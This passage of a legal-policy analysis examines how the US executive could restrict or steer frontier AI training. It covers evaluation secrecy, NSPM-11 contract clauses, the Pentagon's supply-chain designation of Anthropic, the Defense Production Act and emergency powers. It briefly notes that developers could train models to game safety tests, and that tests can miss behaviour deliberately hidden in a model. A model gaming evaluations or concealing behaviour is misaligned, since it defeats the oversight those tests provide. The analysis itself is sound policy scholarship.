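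The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government impose secrecy on private ideas, but only through the patent system. The Patent Office lets defense agencies inspect applications whose publication might harm national security. If an agency objects, the office orders the applicant to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. In peacetime an order lasts for up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. The applicant can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. Anyone who breaks the order risks losing the right to a patent and may face prosecution.

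A developer that keeps a training method as a trade secret never files an application, so the act gives the government little power over it. An order also restricts only the disclosure of an invention, so a company under one could in principle still use the technique to train its next model if it kept the details secret.

So neither law gives the executive a veto over private training. Officials can get broader secrecy through agreements that make confidentiality a condition of seeing the framework or receiving test results. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the surrounding framework. The White House made a separate decision to keep the whole framework from the public.

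### Reasons for secrecy and its costs

Tests lose much of their value once people can read them. The questions end up in training data, and a developer that knew them could train its model to score below the threshold without making it safer. Tests may also rely on unfixed software flaws, which attackers could exploit if the tests were published. Companies might refuse to submit models if the results became public.

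Restricting early access can also let hospitals and banks use a new model to repair some of their systems before criminals get it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May, new models could find software flaws with extraordinary speed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos. A public list of partners would show attackers which organizations had the model and which did not.

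These are good reasons to hide test questions, results and some partners' names, but not to hide how long a review lasts, who makes the final decision or how a company can contest it. Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question, because a developer could aim just below it. But companies that take part learn whether their models cross it, and one that submitted several versions could probably work out roughly where it is. Forlini found it unclear whether the White House had acted for national security or to avoid comments from outside researchers. Secrecy also creates a security problem. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models, concentrated in federal systems, could attract attackers.

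Classified tests and unpublished rules deprive courts of the material they need to judge the executive's conduct. Federal agencies must generally publish rules that bind the public, but the government can argue that a voluntary framework isn't binding and so doesn't have to be published. An informal "green light" may leave no written decision for a judge to examine. If a company sued, the government could ask to show the judge classified evidence that the company's lawyers might never see, and American judges usually defer to the executive on national security.

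Members of Congress can receive classified briefings, but they cannot repeat in public what they learn, and many of their staff lack clearances. The Center for American Progress reported that several senators had to write to the administration for basic information about the framework. Without that information, Congress also struggles to decide how much money the scheme needs. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relied on existing funds and did not make clear what resources the technical work would need.

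Companies that saw the draft can plan their launches with more confidence than smaller developers can. A developer that does not know the threshold must either submit a model that may not need review or release it and hope officials do not object. For firms that use the models, early access can matter as much as approval. A security company that gets a new model weeks before its competitors can offer customers better protection, and officials do not have to tell the others why they were left out.

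Political parties could face the same problem. Conner imagines the administration secretly accepting the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that this has happened, and a party committee would hardly fit the order's stated aims of secure innovation and stronger infrastructure. But even if the excluded party learned of the decision in time, section 5(c) would prevent it from suing to enforce those aims.

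## Defense contracts, blacklisting and compulsory production

The US government can also influence AI developers as a customer. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies buy frontier models, and the executive can set the terms of those purchases, exclude a supplier it distrusts, or order a company to serve the government before its other customers. Each of these powers could affect what kind of model a developer trains next, or whether it gets the computing power to train one, although Congress did not design any of them to control AI training. In a dispute with Anthropic in early 2026, officials used or threatened all three.

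### Contract terms under Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, three days after his order on reviewing models before release, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It covers AI at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. The memorandum directs officials rather than companies, so its terms bind only developers that sell to these agencies, directly or as subcontractors.

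Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Without such a rule, a developer that disapproved of a war might be able to switch off a military tool during the fighting.

Davidson imagined a company building in an off switch as a safeguard against a coup. A supplier that accepted the same clause, section 2(c), could not keep such a switch, even openly.

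It is less clear whether the clause covers a model trained to refuse illegal orders. The company would not be interfering after delivery, and officials could discover the refusals in testing before accepting the model. But an official who disliked the refusals could argue that they prevent the system's use. Section 2(c) also requires systems to be "steerable," and section 3(a) calls for autonomous weapons that "respect the chain of command." The memorandum defines that chain as a means to "a lawful objective," so it does not require obedience to unlawful orders, but it leaves open who decides what is lawful.

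Developers want government business, so these terms could influence how they train successor models. A company can train separate models for the government, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, and leave its main models unchanged. But separate training costs money, so a company that expects officials to reject a model with firm limits may leave those limits out of the underlying model.

Section 3(b) directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. They can terminate for convenience, which normally means paying for work already done, or for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract and can harm its chances of winning others. Agency heads may keep a supplier they need by granting a waiver of up to a year, but must report the waiver to two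 White House advisers. The memorandum does not define a pattern of conduct. The policies in section 2 cover quick access to new models, reliability, civil liberties and more, so an official could probably cite one of them against a supplier that had fallen out with the administration.

Section 4(a) directs agencies to change their purchasing procedures so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. In May, the Pentagon had announced agreements to use eight companies' AI on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Buying from several companies gives the government a reason to keep several developers in business, and would let it use one company's models to check another's. Having several suppliers also weakens each one's bargaining position, because officials can turn to a competitor if one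 refuses a term.

Section 2(d) forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance," to censor free speech or to embed ideological bias, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The civil liberties group EPIC dismissed the memorandum's assurances about rights as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The surveillance limit adds little to existing law, since it forbids only surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorized. As with Executive Order 14409, nobody can sue to enforce the memorandum.

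The memorandum also prepares for AI development within the government. Section 2(b) lets agencies develop their own systems when commercial ones are unsuitable, and section 4(b) calls for a plan to commission secure, advanced computing facilities, which Congress would have to fund.

### How the Anthropic dispute began

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, then signed an agreement with the company in July 2025 worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions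 for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude with permission for "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had written existing surveillance law without considering AI's abilities. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

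On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and the Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

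### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. The older one, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive Pentagon systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines the risk more broadly, to include sabotage or manipulation by "any person." The act could exclude a company from potentially all federal contracts, according to an analysis at Lawfare, which found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

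On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the California district court ruled against the designation under section 3252. She found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it the advance notice and chance to respond that the Fifth Amendment requires. Much of her evidence came from the officials. Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's "arrogance" and rhetoric, and the four-page memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's hostility "through the press" as part of the risk. Yet the day after the designation, the Pentagon official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

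The memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during military operations. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government's lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance." The California district court replied that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model and that the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. Lin also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over contract terms.

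The government's fallback argument is the part of the case most relevant to successor training. If officials may exclude a company because they distrust how it will train its next model, they have a reason to demand to inspect that training or to have some control over it. The government's worry has some basis, since tests can miss behavior that a developer has deliberately hidden. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its argument rested only on distrust of the company.

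On September 25, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding a risk that the statute covered, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology, and found that he had not exceeded his authority under the act or the Constitution.

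The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war.

Both designation rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes. The broader definition in the 2018 act may explain some of the difference between them, but the judges also seem to disagree about how closely a court should examine a national security claim. Lin treated the officials' words as evidence of their motive, while the appeals court was much more willing to defer to the military's judgment of its own systems. A company facing a similar label cannot know which approach its judges will take.

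Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The case was still open in mid-November. Meanwhile, Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the September ruling supports the restrictions on using Claude in the military and in contractors' Pentagon work.

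### The case for military control over lawful uses

If a supplier can forbid uses of its product that the law allows, its chief executive gains a say in military policy without being elected. The armed forces answer to an elected president and to Congress, which makes the laws on war and surveillance, while a company answers to its owners. Hegseth made this argument when he accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

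A company's limits could also leave the military waiting for its answer while under attack. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary who wrote the risk memorandum, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

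These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons to blacklist a company. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, and Amodei publicly agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals judges that the government can just not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

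The government's case would be stronger if it had no other supplier. In 2026 it had other options, as Hegseth himself told Amodei. But self-improving AI could give one developer a long lead. If that company refused, the military might be left with a much worse system than a foreign enemy had, and the company's terms of service would then come close to a veto.

### What blacklisting could do to the next model

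A company that loses government contracts can still train models, but it has less money for chips. After the February announcements, more than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. The company feared losing several billion dollars of its 2026 revenue if all the measures took full effect.

Hegseth's ban on commercial activity could have done far more damage. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and also sells cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the ban would have forced Amazon and every other cloud company with military business to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic could have lost the chips it needed for its next training run, although no official had examined or forbidden that run.

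The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban, and Lin ruled it unlawful. Justice Department lawyers also said that the designation under section 3252 would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But Lin noted that the Pentagon could enforce such a ban quietly, by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud company with large military contracts might then rent its scarce chips to a less controversial developer, and a court would have no written order to strike down.

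### Priority, allocation and information under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the government do more than choose suppliers. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* quotes former senator Phil Gramm calling it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law." Presidents have used it for purposes ranging from missile production to deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to rebuild weapons stocks after the conflict with Iran, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

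The act defines national defense broadly enough to include energy and the protection of critical infrastructure, so the executive can issue priority orders for much more than weapons. A company must normally accept such an order and fill it first, even if this delays deliveries to other customers. A company that willfully disobeys can face a fine, and its managers can face up to a year in prison.

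Allocation lets the executive decide how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. For example, the executive could direct a chipmaker to reserve part of its output for military projects. To control distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal supply.

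The act also lets officials demand the information they need to administer it. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. They had to disclose current and planned training, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. Trump revoked it in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether the act allowed these requirements.

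Officials would have learned from these reports that a training run was planned and where the necessary chips were. An executive that wanted those chips would then have known which company to send a priority order to. The reports would not have been requests for permission to train.

### A priority order that delays a training run

Suppose a developer has rented a cluster of 100,000 chips from a cloud company for a 90-day pretraining run, which needs 9 million chip-days of work. Just before the run starts, the Pentagon, which wants to train and run its own models, sends the cloud company a priority order for 50,000 of the chips for 120 days.

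The developer starts with the other 50,000 chips and completes 6 million chip-days of work in 120 days. It then gets the whole cluster and finishes the remaining 3 million in 30 days. The run takes 150 days instead of 90, a delay of about two months. If the model is too large to train efficiently on half the cluster, the developer must wait 120 days to begin. For a capability that doubles every three months, an unaffected rival would be about 1.6 times ahead after the shorter delay and 2.5 times ahead after the longer one.

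The cloud company could shorten the delay if it had spare chips elsewhere. If not, the developer has little recourse against the company, because the act protects companies from claims for damages when they break a contract to comply with an order. The developer is not a party to the order and may never learn why the Pentagon wanted the chips. An official who wanted to slow the developer down could choose the cluster it was about to use over an idle one, and a court would struggle to distinguish that choice from one based on real military need.

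A developer that owns its data centers has more protection against priority orders. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse to supply something that it keeps only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A developer that rents out spare computing capacity loses some of this protection. Much larger government orders could lead to the de facto ban on private frontier training that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

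### What the act clearly permits and what is untested

| What the executive might do | Position under the act |
|---|---|
| Have its orders for chips or cloud computing filled before private ones | Permitted if the order serves national defense, though no court has considered a case that delayed a frontier training run |
| Demand information about planned training runs | Biden did this, but no court ruled on it |
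| Make a developer supply the military with a model it already sells | Probably permitted, but untested |
| Make a developer drop its limits on how the military uses a model | Untested |
| Make a developer train a model to the government's design | Untested, and harder to justify |
| Forbid a private training run | No provision directly gives this power |
| Take ownership of a data center or its chips | Congress let the act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense |

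Hegseth's threat to Anthropic was about limits on use. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that the two prohibitions were regular terms and that it had never sold an unrestricted Claude. The government could have answered that Anthropic already supplied the model and that the prohibitions existed only in the contract. The California order supports the point about the contract, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions. Removing them would not have required any new training.

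It would be different if the model itself refused, because the developer would then have to train a new version and the government would be ordering a product that did not exist. The government would also be telling engineers what values to build into a model, which they could challenge as compelled speech. If a court upheld such an order, the executive would have some control over the content of successor training, which is more than a veto over whether a run may start. If the government then took over the company's facilities, the Constitution's limits on seizing private property would matter too.

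The threat also weakened the government's case for the blacklist. The California district court observed that using the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger.

### The act's expiry date

Most of the act's powers are temporary. They were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to December 11. The stopgap funding law containing this extension passed the Senate 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. If Congress lets the act lapse, as it did in October and November 2025, the executive loses its main legal basis for new priority orders until lawmakers renew the act.

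A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, would extend the act for five years and set more conditions for using priority orders and allocation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would also limit executive control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market to one year, with up to 180 more days if the president personally reported to Congress that the extension was essential to national defense. At the doubling rates used above, an excluded developer could fall very far behind in a year.

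## Emergency powers and the limits set by Congress and the courts

Export letters, contract terms and priority orders each cover only part of what a developer does. A president who wanted to go further could declare a national emergency, which would give access to powers that Congress has included in many different statutes. *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018, last updated June 2024), from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists 150 of these powers. A president's declaration can make 137 of them available, and the other 13 require a declaration by Congress.

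Most of these powers have nothing to do with AI. One, for example, lets officials waive weight limits for trucks carrying jet fuel on a stretch of highway in Maine. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and section 706 of the Communications Act are much more closely related to training a model.

### Declaring an emergency

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president alone decides whether an emergency exists, and the act does not define "emergency." The president must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures*. The president must also name the statutes whose powers the government will use.

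An emergency expires after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. Presidents renew freely, and dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in effect, including the first, over the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, as Chief Justice John Roberts noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The government argued in that case that judges cannot review a declaration at all, but the Court ruled on other grounds.

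### The economic powers act and its exception for information

Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, and presidents mostly use it for sanctions, such as freezing a foreign official's bank account. It applies when an "unusual and extraordinary threat" comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest," according to the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*. Officials can also demand records of such dealings before they take place, and could learn of a planned training run that way.

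To stop a training run under IEEPA, the government would need a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. It could easily cite a threat, since foreign spies want to steal model weights. A foreign interest would be harder to show if an American company were training its own model on its own chips in the United States. The government could point to foreign shareholders, a foreign landlord or a foreign customer who has paid in advance. But if a few foreign shareholders brought all of a company's assets under IEEPA, a president could use the act to direct almost any large American business, and a court would hesitate to read it that way.

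IEEPA also has an exception for "informational materials," which bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of information in any format, from films to news feeds. The exception does not cover some material that the government controls to prevent terrorism or the spread of weapons. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. The customer that sued over the Fable order in June 2026 argued that the model and its answers were also informational materials, according to Harvard Law Review.

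The exception protects a developer's exports better than its training. A training run that stays in the United States imports and exports nothing, so the developer would have to argue that a ban on creating a model indirectly bans the export of the model's answers. But if the government cited the company's foreign customers to show a foreign interest, it would be relying on the kind of trade the exception may protect.

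### Powers over communications

JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes section 706 as a set of sweeping powers for "wartime" or a "national emergency," but the U.S. Code is more restrictive for wire communications, the networks that matter most to AI. The president can close or take over radio stations in any proclaimed national emergency, but can do the same to wire networks only after proclaiming a war or a threat of war. President Roosevelt used the wire power after the United States entered the Second World War. The government must compensate owners when it uses their facilities.

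A training cluster contains thousands of chips that exchange data over cables, so a government lawyer could call it a "facility" for wire communication. That reading would be strained, because Congress wrote the provision in 1942 for telephone and telegraph networks. Officials would have a stronger legal case for cutting only the cables that connect the data center to the outside world. This would interrupt a training run spread over several sites and cut off the company's customers, but a run at a single site with all its data already loaded could continue.

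### Why Congress can rarely end an emergency

Congress can end an emergency by passing a joint resolution, which goes to the president for signature like an ordinary bill. A president who wants to keep the emergency will veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each house, or 290 of 435 representatives and 67 of 100 senators if everyone votes. Thirty-four senators can therefore keep an emergency going even if every other member of Congress wants it to end.

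The 1976 act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The resolution needed only a simple majority in each house, or 218 representatives and 51 senators at full attendance. IEEPA contained a similar provision, and senators could not filibuster the resolution because the law required a vote, according to Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto* (2026).

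The U.S. Supreme Court ended this arrangement in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*. Immigration officials had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. The law let either house of Congress cancel such a decision by its own resolution, and the House of Representatives did so in Chadha's case. The justices held that when Congress changes the legal rights of people outside the legislature, both houses must pass the measure and present it to the president. This reasoning also invalidated the concurrent resolutions in the emergency laws. In 1985 Congress amended the National Emergencies Act to require a joint resolution "enacted into law," according to the statutory notes at CustomsMobile. Section 706 still lets Congress cut short the wire power by concurrent resolution, but a court would probably not enforce that provision.

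President Trump tested the new rule in 2019, when he declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall that Congress had refused to fund. The House voted 248 to 181 and the Senate 53 to 36 to end the emergency, according to the Cato Institute. At that turnout, overriding a veto required 286 representatives and 60 senators. Weitzman (2021) concludes in *Back to Good* that majorities in both houses can no longer take these powers away. Lawfare's *The Supreme Court’s Contribution to the Confrontation Over Emergency Powers* predicted that opponents of an emergency would go to court instead, because Congress's role had become largely symbolic.

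Congress would also be slow, even with enough votes. The act gives a committee 15 days to report a resolution and the full house three more to vote. The second house then has the same time, so the two can take 36 days. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the resolution, so an override vote might come about seven weeks after the process begins. Either house can vote to set its deadlines aside, and the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* notes that the law does not explain how to calculate them.

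Control of spending gives Congress much more leverage over a president who wants to build something, such as a national AI project, than over one who wants to stop something, since a letter forbidding a training run costs the government almost nothing.

### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

The leading case on what a president can do without Congress comes from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Harry Truman feared that a national steel strike would cut off the supply of weapons. Hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. He cited his general powers as president and commander in chief rather than a statute.

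The steel companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them six to three, according to Annenberg Classroom. Justice Hugo Black's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute allowed this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow seizures in such emergencies. Black also rejected the argument that the president's military command authorized the seizure, writing that taking private property to keep factories running was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities."

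Judges now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, which sorts presidential actions into three categories:

- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it combines the president's own authority with everything Congress can delegate.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight," where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
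- **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb," and a court can uphold the action only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other ways to obtain supplies or settle the dispute, and Truman had used none of them.

Jackson also looked at emergency powers abroad. Germany's constitution after the First World War let its president suspend individual rights without parliament's agreement. Governments used this power more than 250 times in 13 years, until Hitler obtained a suspension that was never lifted. Britain gave its ministers enormous powers in both world wars, but Parliament could dismiss the ministers and take the powers back. Jackson concluded that emergency powers are compatible with free government only when someone other than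 the executive controls them. Since *Chadha*, American emergency law meets that standard only when two-thirds of both houses are willing to oppose the president or a court intervenes.

### The 2026 ruling on tariffs

In February 2025 President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to announce tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing the trade in illegal drugs. In April he used it again for tariffs on goods from almost every country, citing trade deficits. No earlier president had used the act for tariffs. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the act does not authorize tariffs.

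The binding part of the decision is narrow. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, and six justices agreed that this does not include a power to tax them. They declined to define the other limits of the power to regulate imports.

Roberts went further in a part of his opinion that only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined. He argued that under the major questions doctrine, a president who claims a power of great economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, even in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that this broader argument is not binding because the other three justices in the majority reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

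The ruling does not settle whether a president could use IEEPA to stop a training run, because a ban is not a tax and the act lists "prohibit" among its powers. But the six justices described the listed powers as ways to sanction foreigners or to control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, which poorly describes an American company training a model at home. The company's lawyers would also cite Roberts's demand for clear authorization, though they would need at least two more votes for that argument.

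The ruling also left the underlying emergencies in place. Trump then ended tariffs on countries that supplied oil to Cuba but kept the emergency he had declared to impose them, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

### A secret order to stop training

Suppose four American companies are training successor models. The president sends each chief executive a classified letter that orders a halt to every training run above 10^27 operations, because foreign agents have penetrated the companies and could steal the results. A fifth project, whose owner supports the president, may continue because officials consider it secure. The four companies may still sell their existing models and train smaller ones, but they may not tell anyone about the letter.

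The stated reason could be true. Announcing the halt might warn the spies, and the fifth project might have the best security. Neither the secrecy nor the exemption proves that the president is acting in bad faith, and a judge would have to rule without knowing whether that is the case.

| Possible legal basis | Main obstacle | Could the halt stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
| IEEPA, with a new emergency | The act covers only property with a foreign interest | The declaration must be public, but the letters need not be |
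| IEEPA, with an existing emergency | The same, and the old emergency must fit the new threat | Possibly from the public, but the president must report to Congress immediately |
| Section 706, wire communications | It requires a war or threat of war and was not written for computing | No, because the president must proclaim the war or threat |
| Export control law | It does not cover training that stays among Americans in the United States | Yes |
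| Defense Production Act | It can divert chips but does not directly allow a ban on training | For a time |
| The president's own constitutional powers | The steel ruling | Yes |

A president who wanted secrecy would probably try to use IEEPA under an existing emergency. One candidate is Executive Order 13873, which concerns foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology. Harvard Law Review considered it as another way to justify the Fable order, but judged this basis shaky because Executive Order 13873 was designed to deal with imports. An order that stopped American companies from training their own models would fit it even less well.

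If that argument failed, the government could say that Congress had been silent, since bills to create training permits have not become law. The halt would then fall in Jackson's zone of twilight. The companies could answer that Congress requires presidents to declare emergencies openly and limits IEEPA to foreign interests, so a secret halt to domestic training conflicts with its will. Their case would be weaker than the steel companies' in one respect, because failing to pass a bill shows Congress's will less clearly than voting a power down. With no statute plainly supporting the halt, they would still have the better legal argument.

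### Who would know and who could sue

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic four days after it was dated, and a customer sued a week later. A halt to training would be easier to hide, because no product would disappear and the company could use the idle chips to serve customers.

News of the halt would probably leak within weeks, because many people would know something about it. Engineers would see the run stop, lawyers and directors would discuss the letter, and any cloud company that rented out the chips would have to learn of the halt. The executive has long kept some emergency plans secret. According to the Brennan Center, there is little public record of "presidential emergency action documents," which officials draft in advance for a crisis. But few people need to see an unused draft, while a halt would affect hundreds of employees.

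Officials can classify their own letter, and anyone with a security clearance who leaked it would risk prosecution. Stopping a company from saying it had paused a run would be much harder, because the First Amendment protects its speech and none of the emergency statutes clearly lets the president silence a private company. IEEPA also requires the president to explain the action to Congress immediately. The president might send only a classified report to a few members, but one of them could reveal the halt in a speech, because the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress.

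Each of the four companies could sue, because the order would directly harm its business. The fifth project would have no reason to. Other people would struggle to get into court because federal judges require a concrete personal injury, and a customer has no clear right to a model that does not exist yet. Individual members of Congress can rarely sue over a president's misuse of power. One willing company would be enough, but all four might be reluctant to sue if they need the government's goodwill for contracts, export licenses and reviews of their current models.

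The company that sued could ask to keep its filings sealed at first. IEEPA also lets the government show classified evidence to the judge alone.

### How fast a court could act

A district judge can suspend a government order within days, but higher courts often restore it while they consider the case. In 1952 the steel companies won an injunction 22 days after President Truman ordered the seizure of their mills, and an appeals court suspended the injunction the same day. The government kept the mills until the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after the order.

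The tariff case took much longer. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs but paused their own decisions, so the worldwide tariffs remained in force for 324 days after Trump announced them. The U.S. Supreme Court docket for *Learning Resources, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Donald J. Trump* (2025) records that importers asked the justices in June 2025, eight months before the decision, to speed up the case.

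A judge asked to lift a halt on training would have to consider the chance that the government was right about the spies. Because stolen weights cannot be recovered but a delayed training run can start later, judges would be more likely to leave the halt in place during the lawsuit. The companies could reply that the delay would also do permanent damage because the fifth project would keep improving, but they would need to persuade the judge of this early in the case.

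### What obedience would depend on

The president's letter would depend on company staff to stop the run, and they would have strong reasons to obey. A civil penalty under IEEPA can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a company that violated the order by using a $3 billion computing contract could face a $6 billion penalty. Willful violations are crimes. Like the Defense Production Act, IEEPA protects those who comply from liability, so a cloud company would have little reason to resist on its customer's behalf.

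The president would also need government officials to monitor the clusters and Justice Department lawyers to defend the order. Secrecy would make the order harder to enforce, because prosecutors would have to reveal it to punish a company that openly continued its run. The company could then challenge the order's legality in court and might well win, so much of the halt's force would come from companies' fear of a legal fight.

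If the companies won, enforcing the ruling would depend on the executive branch, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department. The record so far is good, since Truman promptly returned the steel mills and Trump withdrew the IEEPA tariffs. But a president can comply with a ruling and then try another statute. In his dissent in the tariff case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested that other laws might allow most or all of the same tariffs. A president who lost the first case about training could likewise issue a new order on a different legal basis, and the companies would have to sue again.

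### The delay compared with the pace of AI

The table below shows the fifth project's estimated lead when the halt ended, using Jaffe and Sherburn's doubling times for efficiency in choosing experiments (3 months) and for the quality of final results (14.6 months). As in the earlier calculation, only the favored project improves during the halt.

| When the halt ends | Lead at a 3-month doubling | Lead at a 14.6-month doubling |
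|---|---|---|
| After 14 days, if a judge suspends it and higher courts do not intervene | 1.1 times | 1.02 times |
| After 55 days, as in the steel case | 1.5 times | 1.1 times |
| After 324 days, as with the worldwide tariffs | 12 times | 1.7 times |

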